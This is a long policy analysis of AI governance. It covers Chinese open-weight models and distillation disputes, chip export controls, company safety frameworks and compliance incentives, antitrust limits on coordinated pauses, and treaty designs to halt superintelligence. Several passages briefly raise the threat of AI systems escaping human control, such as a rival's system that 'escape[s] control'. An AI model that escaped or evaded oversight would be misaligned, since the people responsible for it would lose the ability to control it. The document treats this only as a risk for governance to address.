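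A coalition that keeps chips from China would therefore still have Chinese AI within its own borders. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars of computing, according to the House report, and no government can recall it. An agreement that required safety tests before release would not cover these models unless their Chinese developers also took part. Running the largest ones still takes advanced chips. McGuire notes that Kimi K3 is too big to run on an ordinary computer and that almost all the cloud chips suitable for it come from American firms.

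### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The House committees say that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers. McGuire adds that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model could learn to do this from text that Claude's users have posted online.

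In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, because American laboratories routinely distil their own models. The American complaint is about distilling another developer's model without permission, which the developers' terms forbid. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry objected strongly and said that Chinese companies' services are safe and reliable, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

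The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the American view is right, chip controls leave open the main channel for what Gan, in a model of a pause, calls diffusion. McGuire replies that distillation replaces only part of training, so a company cut off from American compute would struggle with the rest.

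### Do the controls help or hurt the chances of a deal?

Supporters argue that the controls slow a dangerous rival and give the United States something to offer in negotiations. Critics argue that the controls destroy the trust an agreement would need and push China to build its own industry.

The figures support the claim that the controls have left China with less compute than it would otherwise have. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted destinations had been generating 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has fallen over time, to about 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Revenue and compute are different measures, and soaring American investment would have reduced China's share even without the controls. But Huawei's worst shortages are of items the controls cover, and SemiAnalysis reports that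 using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

We can't tell from the gap between American and Chinese models how much this loss mattered. A steady seven-month gap could mean that the controls achieved little, or that China would have caught up without them. Distillation makes the comparison even harder. If American companies blocked it and Chinese models then fell further behind, that would suggest that distillation had been hiding the effect of the chip shortage.

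The critics are right that Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly under the controls, which gave them customers with few alternatives. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls, and later turned down Nvidia's H20 chip when the United States was willing to sell it. Lifting the controls now would probably not end the drive for self-reliance. Epoch AI's and Futurum's forecasts for 2028 differ enough that Huawei's output that year should show which was closer.

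As leverage, the controls have won concessions on minerals but not on AI safety. China had itself restricted those minerals, some of them in response to American measures, so part of what the United States gained was relief from retaliation. China's hold on rare earths also gives it more leverage than the Soviet Union ever had over CoCom.

The November rule is a small test of the argument about trust. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes that description from China's foreign ministry. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi, and threatened countermeasures. Yet the two leaders met three days after the rule's release and spoke warmly of each other, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal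 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The controls evidently don't prevent talks. But George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. A friendly meeting is also a poor guide to whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly tested whether China would accept inspections in exchange for chips, which is the strongest version of the case for leverage. The US chip export rules set no condition that China could meet to have them lifted, and Washington has loosened and tightened them for reasons unrelated to Chinese AI safety. To accept such a deal, Chinese leaders would have to believe that a future US president would keep it, even though the limits changed almost every year over four years.

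## Safety commitments among AI companies

AI companies can change their plans without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Since 2023, the largest companies have made a series of safety commitments, which makes them coalition members in their own right.

### Who signed what

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to choose a level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and to state it in a safety framework published by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level.

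Three of the twenty signatories were Chinese (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Most of the Chinese industry made its commitments domestically. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models, protect data and be more open about safety, but did not promise to stop if risk reached a set level.

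Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Membership doesn't limit what a company may build, but members exchange information about threats and write up shared methods. The forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), for example, describes ways to test a model's safeguards, such as hiring outsiders to attack them.

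The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to law than a purely voluntary pledge, because a company that signs and follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. About two dozen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules overreach. Both companies must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

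Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

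### What they delivered

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers that had published a frontier safety policy by late 2025. All twelve had made the Seoul commitments, ten at the summit and Magic and Nvidia afterwards. The eight signatories missing from the list included Mistral and all three Chinese companies.

| Company | Seoul commitments | On METR's list | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
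|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Yes | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed | Did not sign |
| Zhipu | Signed | No | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | Did not sign | Did not sign |

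In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of the shortfall was in measures that a competitor's framework already included.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on an older set of promises, made to the White House from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was only 17%. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had better security than their scores suggest.

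The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index graded safety practices more broadly. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or D−. The graders may be strict, but the gap between the top three and the rest is large.

No one is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken its commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments, and the dispute ended there.

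### Restraint that depends on rivals

The three leading American developers have each written their competitors into their safety frameworks.

Anthropic's clauses are the most explicit. Anthropic had committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the latter unilaterally.

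An appendix to Anthropic's policy covers models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic isn't ahead, it will delay as needed to match its competitors' safety, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can also make that argument.

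Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, states that some of the company's safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Before releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, Google may consider what other public models can do when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, the framework states that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

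Under its April 2025 clause, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework that contains the clause in August 2026, after one of its models came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, so the clause may change.

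### How one holdout loosens the rest

If a fourth developer releases an equally capable model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements and Google can count the risk from its own release as smaller, without either company breaking a commitment. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors no longer applies, because one of them can't show that its model is safe. Its promise to use a lead for safety doesn't apply because it has no lead.

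The total risk can grow even when each company reasons soundly about its own model. Suppose one model without safeguards creates a 10% chance of a disastrous attack. Three other companies then release models with weak safeguards, and each adds two percentage points because it reaches new users. Each company can say that its own addition is small compared with the existing risk, but together they raise the risk from 10% to 16%.

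The argument from marginal risk is strongest for misuse, since an attacker who can already download an unguarded model gains little from a second one. It's much weaker for loss of control, because a rival's unsafe system doesn't make a company's own any less likely to escape control. Google's framework partly reflects this difference, since its tests for deploying models that could automate AI research omit the clause about other public models. But for all these models, Google may accept less security than it recommends if that matches the security of comparable models elsewhere.

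The companies have also kept some limits on themselves. If OpenAI applied its conditions honestly, they would rule out a careless race to lower safety standards, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its appendix doesn't cover.

Competition between AI companies can also raise safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. The EU code can have a similar effect because it requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) interprets as a duty to meet or exceed best practice. One company's improvement can therefore raise what the code requires of the others.

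In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, and that this induces others to race too. The influence is not worth the added racing if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes they are.

### Joining a regime and obeying it

A simple model from 2026 separates a company's decision to join a safety regime from its decision to obey the rules. Joining and obeying is worth V − C − hF, where V is the value of membership, C the cost of compliance, F the fine, and h the chance that inspectors wrongly fine an honest company. Joining and cheating is worth V + G − K − dF, where G is the extra gain from cheating, K the cost of hiding it, and d the chance that inspectors catch it. Staying out is worth zero.

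In the model's main example, if its units are taken as billions of euros, membership is worth €480 million and compliance costs €200 million. Cheating brings in an extra €350 million and costs €100 million to hide. Inspectors fine half of the members who cheat and 6% of honest members.

| Fine | Join and obey | Join and cheat | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.5 billion | €250 million | €480 million | Cheat |
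| €1.5 billion | €190 million | −€20 million | Obey |
| €5 billion | −€20 million | −€1,770 million | Stay out |

A company will both join the agreement and obey it only if the fine for cheating is between about €1.0 billion and €4.7 billion. A smaller fine doesn't deter cheating. If the fine is larger, even a company that means to obey won't join, because it has a 6% chance of being fined by mistake. There would be no upper limit if inspectors never punished an honest company.

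Better detection doesn't have this drawback. With a fine of €1 billion and a 50% chance of catching a cheat, cheating is worth €230 million and obeying €220 million, so the company cheats. If the chance rises to 75%, cheating loses €20 million and obeying is still worth €220 million. But if the chance is below about 16%, no fine works, because any fine big enough to deter cheating also keeps honest companies out. The model assumes better detection costs the members nothing. In practice, inspectors who see more might learn trade secrets, which would make joining less attractive.

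Membership is also worth more when the regime covers more of the industry. In the example, the regime covers 60% of frontier capacity. If a company with 25% left, coverage would fall to 35% and membership would be worth only €280 million. With a fine of €1.5 billion, each remaining company would then lose €10 million by staying and obeying. The departure of one large company could therefore cause the regime to collapse even if no one had cheated.

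The Seoul commitments carry no fine. In the model, cheating is then clearly the better strategy for a company, and the low scores roughly match that prediction. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and staying out of it would be expensive because a company would have to give up the European market.

### Competition law

AI companies that make stronger safety commitments together might break antitrust law. American law is particularly strict with competitors who agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to pause AI development could look like such a limit. Arguing that the agreement improves safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids led to unsafe buildings.

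*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for developers to stop work together when a model failed a safety test, identified antitrust law as an obstacle. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) concluded in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent one. By September 2026, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

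AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since a pause among the leaders would also preserve their lead over any newcomer that had to observe it. A narrower bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

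Some lawyers think AI companies can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law already distinguishes genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. Sharing test methods is probably legally safe. An agreement on when to release new capabilities is much riskier, and the fear of an investigation may be enough to stop companies from trying.

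The law may also help explain the form of the frameworks. A company that announces on its own how it will respond to its rivals has not clearly made an agreement with them. A government order to slow down would avoid the legal problem altogether, and the companies have moved towards asking for one. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among laboratories with government intervention.

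### Investors and open-weight developers

Anthropic's shares jumped when it postponed its next model on 30 November 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), although investors are often expected to punish restraint. Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic delayed the model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Investors may have been pleased by the caution or by the hint of a very capable model, and six weeks is too short to show how they would react to a year-long pause. A long slowdown could be very costly, because roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma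 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Open-weight developers are a harder problem because they can't recall a model once they have published it, and they may be signatories themselves. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but still released a model with strong cyberattack skills, becoming the sort of competitor that the American companies' clauses describe.

### Two rivals and a secret worth keeping

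Rival companies have found it easier to cooperate on narrow tasks. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety problems that their own tests might have missed (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). A year later, they joined Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

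On 5 December 2026 the two companies went a little further in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, and both companies had reported these to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause this research, but the companies did not announce a pause in the statement.

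Cooperation was easy in this case because only two companies had to act, both answer to the same government, and neither would gain much by publishing a way to break codes that its own business relies on. They also gave up very little, since they can keep training more capable models. Outsiders can't check whether the findings are as well guarded as the companies say, but each company has its own reasons to guard them.

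That same month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If an outside developer's model finds the same weaknesses, the secrecy will have helped only until that developer caught up.

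## Plans for AI coalitions with members missing

A capable outsider can undo an AI treaty. Several groups have designed agreements to slow or stop the race to superintelligence, and these differ most in which countries they can work without.

Diplomats faced this problem in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up its veto over punishments while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviets refused, the plan failed, and they tested their own bomb three years later. Proposals for an international agency or monopoly for advanced AI face some of the same obstacles, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

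### A halt led by the United States and China

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide would have to keep it at a monitored site.

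The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size looks harmless now. After three years of threefold reductions, the same chips could match today's 10²⁴-operation model in just over two months.

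The United States and China would make up the executive council, which could add members later and would act only by consensus. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would bear heavy costs.

MIRI argues that such an agreement could work without every country because members would control the supply of chips. Outsiders would get no advanced chips or chipmaking machines, and their existing chips would wear out. Members would also refuse to buy outsiders' AI services or help with their research. Members would get access to shared computing for approved uses, and poorer members would get help with their costs. If sanctions failed to stop an outsider from developing superintelligence, the treaty would recognise a right to use force against the project as a last resort.

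This argument is convincing for most countries, but it assumes that both China and the United States have joined. MIRI's claim that outsiders could not make state-of-the-art hardware is about a coalition of those two countries and their close allies, so "partial adoption" here means that smaller states are missing. If China stayed out, it would have roughly two million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's middle estimate, as well as Huawei's growing output.

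Critics have asked why a superpower would give up authority it might never get back. One of the treaty's designers replied that leaders would sign only if they already feared superintelligence, and would then choose between access to chips inside the agreement and disruption outside it. That reply is more convincing for Brazil than for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

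Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) suggests it could arise as it did in wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler, or China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. One objection is that superintelligence is not a clear, external enemy like an invading army. MIRI answers that the threat will become clearer with time. Another difficulty with the analogy is that none of the seven alliances MIRI lists lasted more than ten years, while the halt might have to last for decades.

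MIRI's *Summary* describes how the two governments could work up to an agreement in stages. They would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs, and later negotiate limits. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but telling a rival about a training run before it starts would be a much bigger step.

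### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A in *AI 2040* in July 2026 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Plan A is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this managed slowdown rather than forecasting it, but thinks it plausible enough to aim for.

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, describes the plan's steps. The two countries take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety. Other countries follow the rules and get data centres, access to AI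 and a share of the wealth, but almost no voting power. The post describes their membership as a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary.

Members would give up secrecy as well as speed, since Plan A makes all AI research public. They would also accept what AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's AI computing if the deal broke down.

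The plan assumes that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the missing 1.5% of China's stock would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden programme would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But nobody has traced chips this thoroughly, and estimates of the number smuggled into China differ by more than a million. Inspectors should do better than outside analysts because they would have both governments' help and the manufacturers' sales records, though a government that meant to cheat would help less than it claimed. In Gan's model, a pause held for less than two years, which is another reason to doubt that one would last from the mid-2030s to 2040.

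*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout and bargain until Xi agrees. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy on such terms. In nuclear deterrence, radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the alarm over AI would come from experts who often disagree. One of Plan A's authors replied that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the current situation even if governments had to muddle through each dispute, and invited the critic to suggest a better procedure.

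The critic also doubts that China would feel it needs the deal, since it leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and may not expect to fall behind in AI. The author accepts that this would weaken China's motive, but points out that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up.

That answer gives one country a motive to agree but removes the other's, and an agreement needs both. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China but make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Forethought, a research organisation, has also pointed out how much the plan would strengthen China. A shared fear of losing control could outweigh these concerns, but the terms of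 the deal can't create that fear. The day after releasing Plan A, Larsen (2026) listed its feasibility in *Plan A* among the questions that still needed research.

### Democracies first

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) set out a plan for a coalition that starts without China. A group of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and deny its rivals chips and the equipment to make them. This would give the coalition a military advantage, and it would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Its rivals would become more isolated until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the same offer.

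The United States and its chip-supplying allies would have to take part. They would give up some sales to China and share some of the benefits, but they would not have to slow down. The last step, in which a nuclear-armed rival is supposed to accept permanent second place peacefully, is untested.

Critics object that the danger crosses the coalition's borders. A system that escapes control in China could harm Americans, and so could one built hastily by a company in California. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a rival that sees itself losing has reason to start a war. Racing also makes loss of control more likely, and the winner's power could undermine democracy at home.

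Defenders can reply that a country with a long lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous without losing its lead. Gan's results support this, since a well-timed 12-month pause by the leader greatly reduced the risk. But the United States leads by only six to nine months, and a government that has raced to win may not stop when it seems closest to winning.

Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown goes beyond this plan, because the slowdown would eventually include China. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say companies would first have to agree on what a slower pace means, for example a limit on capabilities or on the computing used for research. They would then need a way to check one another and a government willing to bind any company that refused, but President Trump has shown no interest. Leicht and Singer think China's opposition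 may soften if Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends starting modestly, by bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety.

### Pressure from the middle powers

Another proposal starts without either superpower. Its designers argue that countries such as Germany, Japan and India can't win the AI race, and they call relying on a superpower's goodwill afterwards a "Vassal's Wager". Brookings reports that five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching that spending.

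These countries would instead use their markets and suppliers as leverage. Members would stop their own dangerous research, restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and restrict imports of their AI services. As an outsider passed agreed red lines, all members would tighten sanctions, up to a full embargo. In the most extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence.

Under its minimum participation rule, the pact would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so that no member had to confront a superpower alone. The European Union and India together would just meet both thresholds. Their coalition would include the Netherlands, so it could withhold ASML's machines. However, ASML builds part of the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against the company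 directly.

A critic of the proposal warned that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make early defection attractive. One of the designers agreed that the first version had not addressed this and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. The designer added that members would need to believe deeply in the danger, including the danger of living under one permanent superpower, because shallower motives would be easy to break. Conviction seems the better answer, because a penalty would have to outweigh anything the United States could threaten, including the loss of military protection, and a penalty that heavy would discourage countries from joining.

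The same critic argued that American or Chinese leaders would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. The designer replied that embargoes could still slow the superpowers while middle powers became more serious about military deterrence. But a threat of force against a nuclear-armed superpower is hard to believe, so in practice the plan depends on trade pressure and on starting early.

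Forethought has suggested nearly the opposite strategy, in which middle powers would help the United States beat China and use Washington's need for them to secure a share of the results. A country could hardly follow both plans, because the chip equipment it supplied to help Washington would also be its main means of pressing Washington to stop.

### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each government enforced agreed safety standards for civilian AI, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee air safety. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips.

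Members would give up some freedom to set their own rules, but they could keep developing AI within the standards. The scheme also sets a condition that outsiders can meet, so China could end its exclusion without changing its political system. Enough large markets would need to take part for certification to be worth having. The scheme's main gap is military AI, since the same model can write software for a bank and an army.

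Tracing AI through a supply chain is the untested part. A customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a car part, and two committees of the US House of Representatives could not determine how widely American companies use Chinese models. Certifying countries would reduce this problem, because each certified government would police its own companies and customs officers could focus on goods from elsewhere. But it would not address the undisclosed use of a downloaded Chinese model inside a certified country.

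### A treaty ready before the crisis

The British think tank Chatham House has argued for drafting AI treaties before a crisis, so that governments have something to sign when an accident changes their minds. MIRI hopes its own draft will serve a similar purpose, and notes that governments often lack the will for a policy and then gain it suddenly.

Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments negotiated a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents. They could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed on the first day. The treaty only required countries to warn one another, not to give up any reactors. This case is therefore good evidence for preparing an AI incident-reporting treaty, but much weaker evidence for preparing a pause.

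A crisis could also make governments race harder, as Sputnik did, and the first serious accident might be too large to recover from. Supporters of early drafting can answer that a panicked government will use whatever text is available, and that preparing a careful draft takes few resources. Testing inspections in advance takes more, but it is needed because a treaty signed in a week is of little use if inspectors need two years to develop their equipment.

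### The day a necessary member says no

| Plan | Members it can't do without | What a refusal leaves |
|---|---|---|
| US–China halt | Both countries | No council, and at most a short American pause |
| Plan A | Both countries | No deal, and probably a race |
| Democracies first | The United States and the chip suppliers | Nothing without the United States, and leaky controls without a supplier |
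| Middle-power pact | Enough countries for the two 20% tests | A pact that waits, or a weaker one if a member leaves later |
| Certified countries | Several large markets | Standards among the rest, with less pressure on outsiders |
| Treaty drafted in advance | Depends on the text | A draft to use later |

If China refused the halt or Plan A, the United States could pause alone, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only around six months. An American government that didn't want to be overtaken would probably keep racing and tighten its chip controls. A failed attempt at either plan could therefore end in something close to Amodei's original coalition, with China more suspicious than before.

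An American refusal would end all three of those plans. The middle-power pact and the certification scheme could still go ahead, as other groups have after losing a large member. Chatham House points out that the other Pacific countries completed their trade agreement after Trump withdrew the United States, and that the EU continued without Britain, which had accounted for 16% of its economy. But the remaining members of a trade agreement still gain from trading with one another, whereas the members of an AI pause would get little protection from their own restraint while American laboratories continued. Their pact would therefore be useful mainly for putting pressure on Washington.

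A chip supplier's refusal to join would matter most if the coalition excluded China. If the United States and China both joined the halt, they could both press the Netherlands to join too, and it would have no large customer left if it refused. If the coalition included only democracies, the Netherlands could refuse and sell to China, probably at a good price.

A member can also refuse to cooperate after joining. In the MIRI design, the council approves surprise inspections and acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other country could still monitor those sites with satellites and its own intelligence agencies, which the treaty protects. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help to dismantle its capacity to build superintelligence. That is four times the notice North Korea had to give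 under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a government determined to race might stop cooperating immediately. Plan A allows a stronger response to an open breach, since the other side could destroy the defector's computing capacity. But it would lose its own in return, so it might tolerate small violations that gradually grow.
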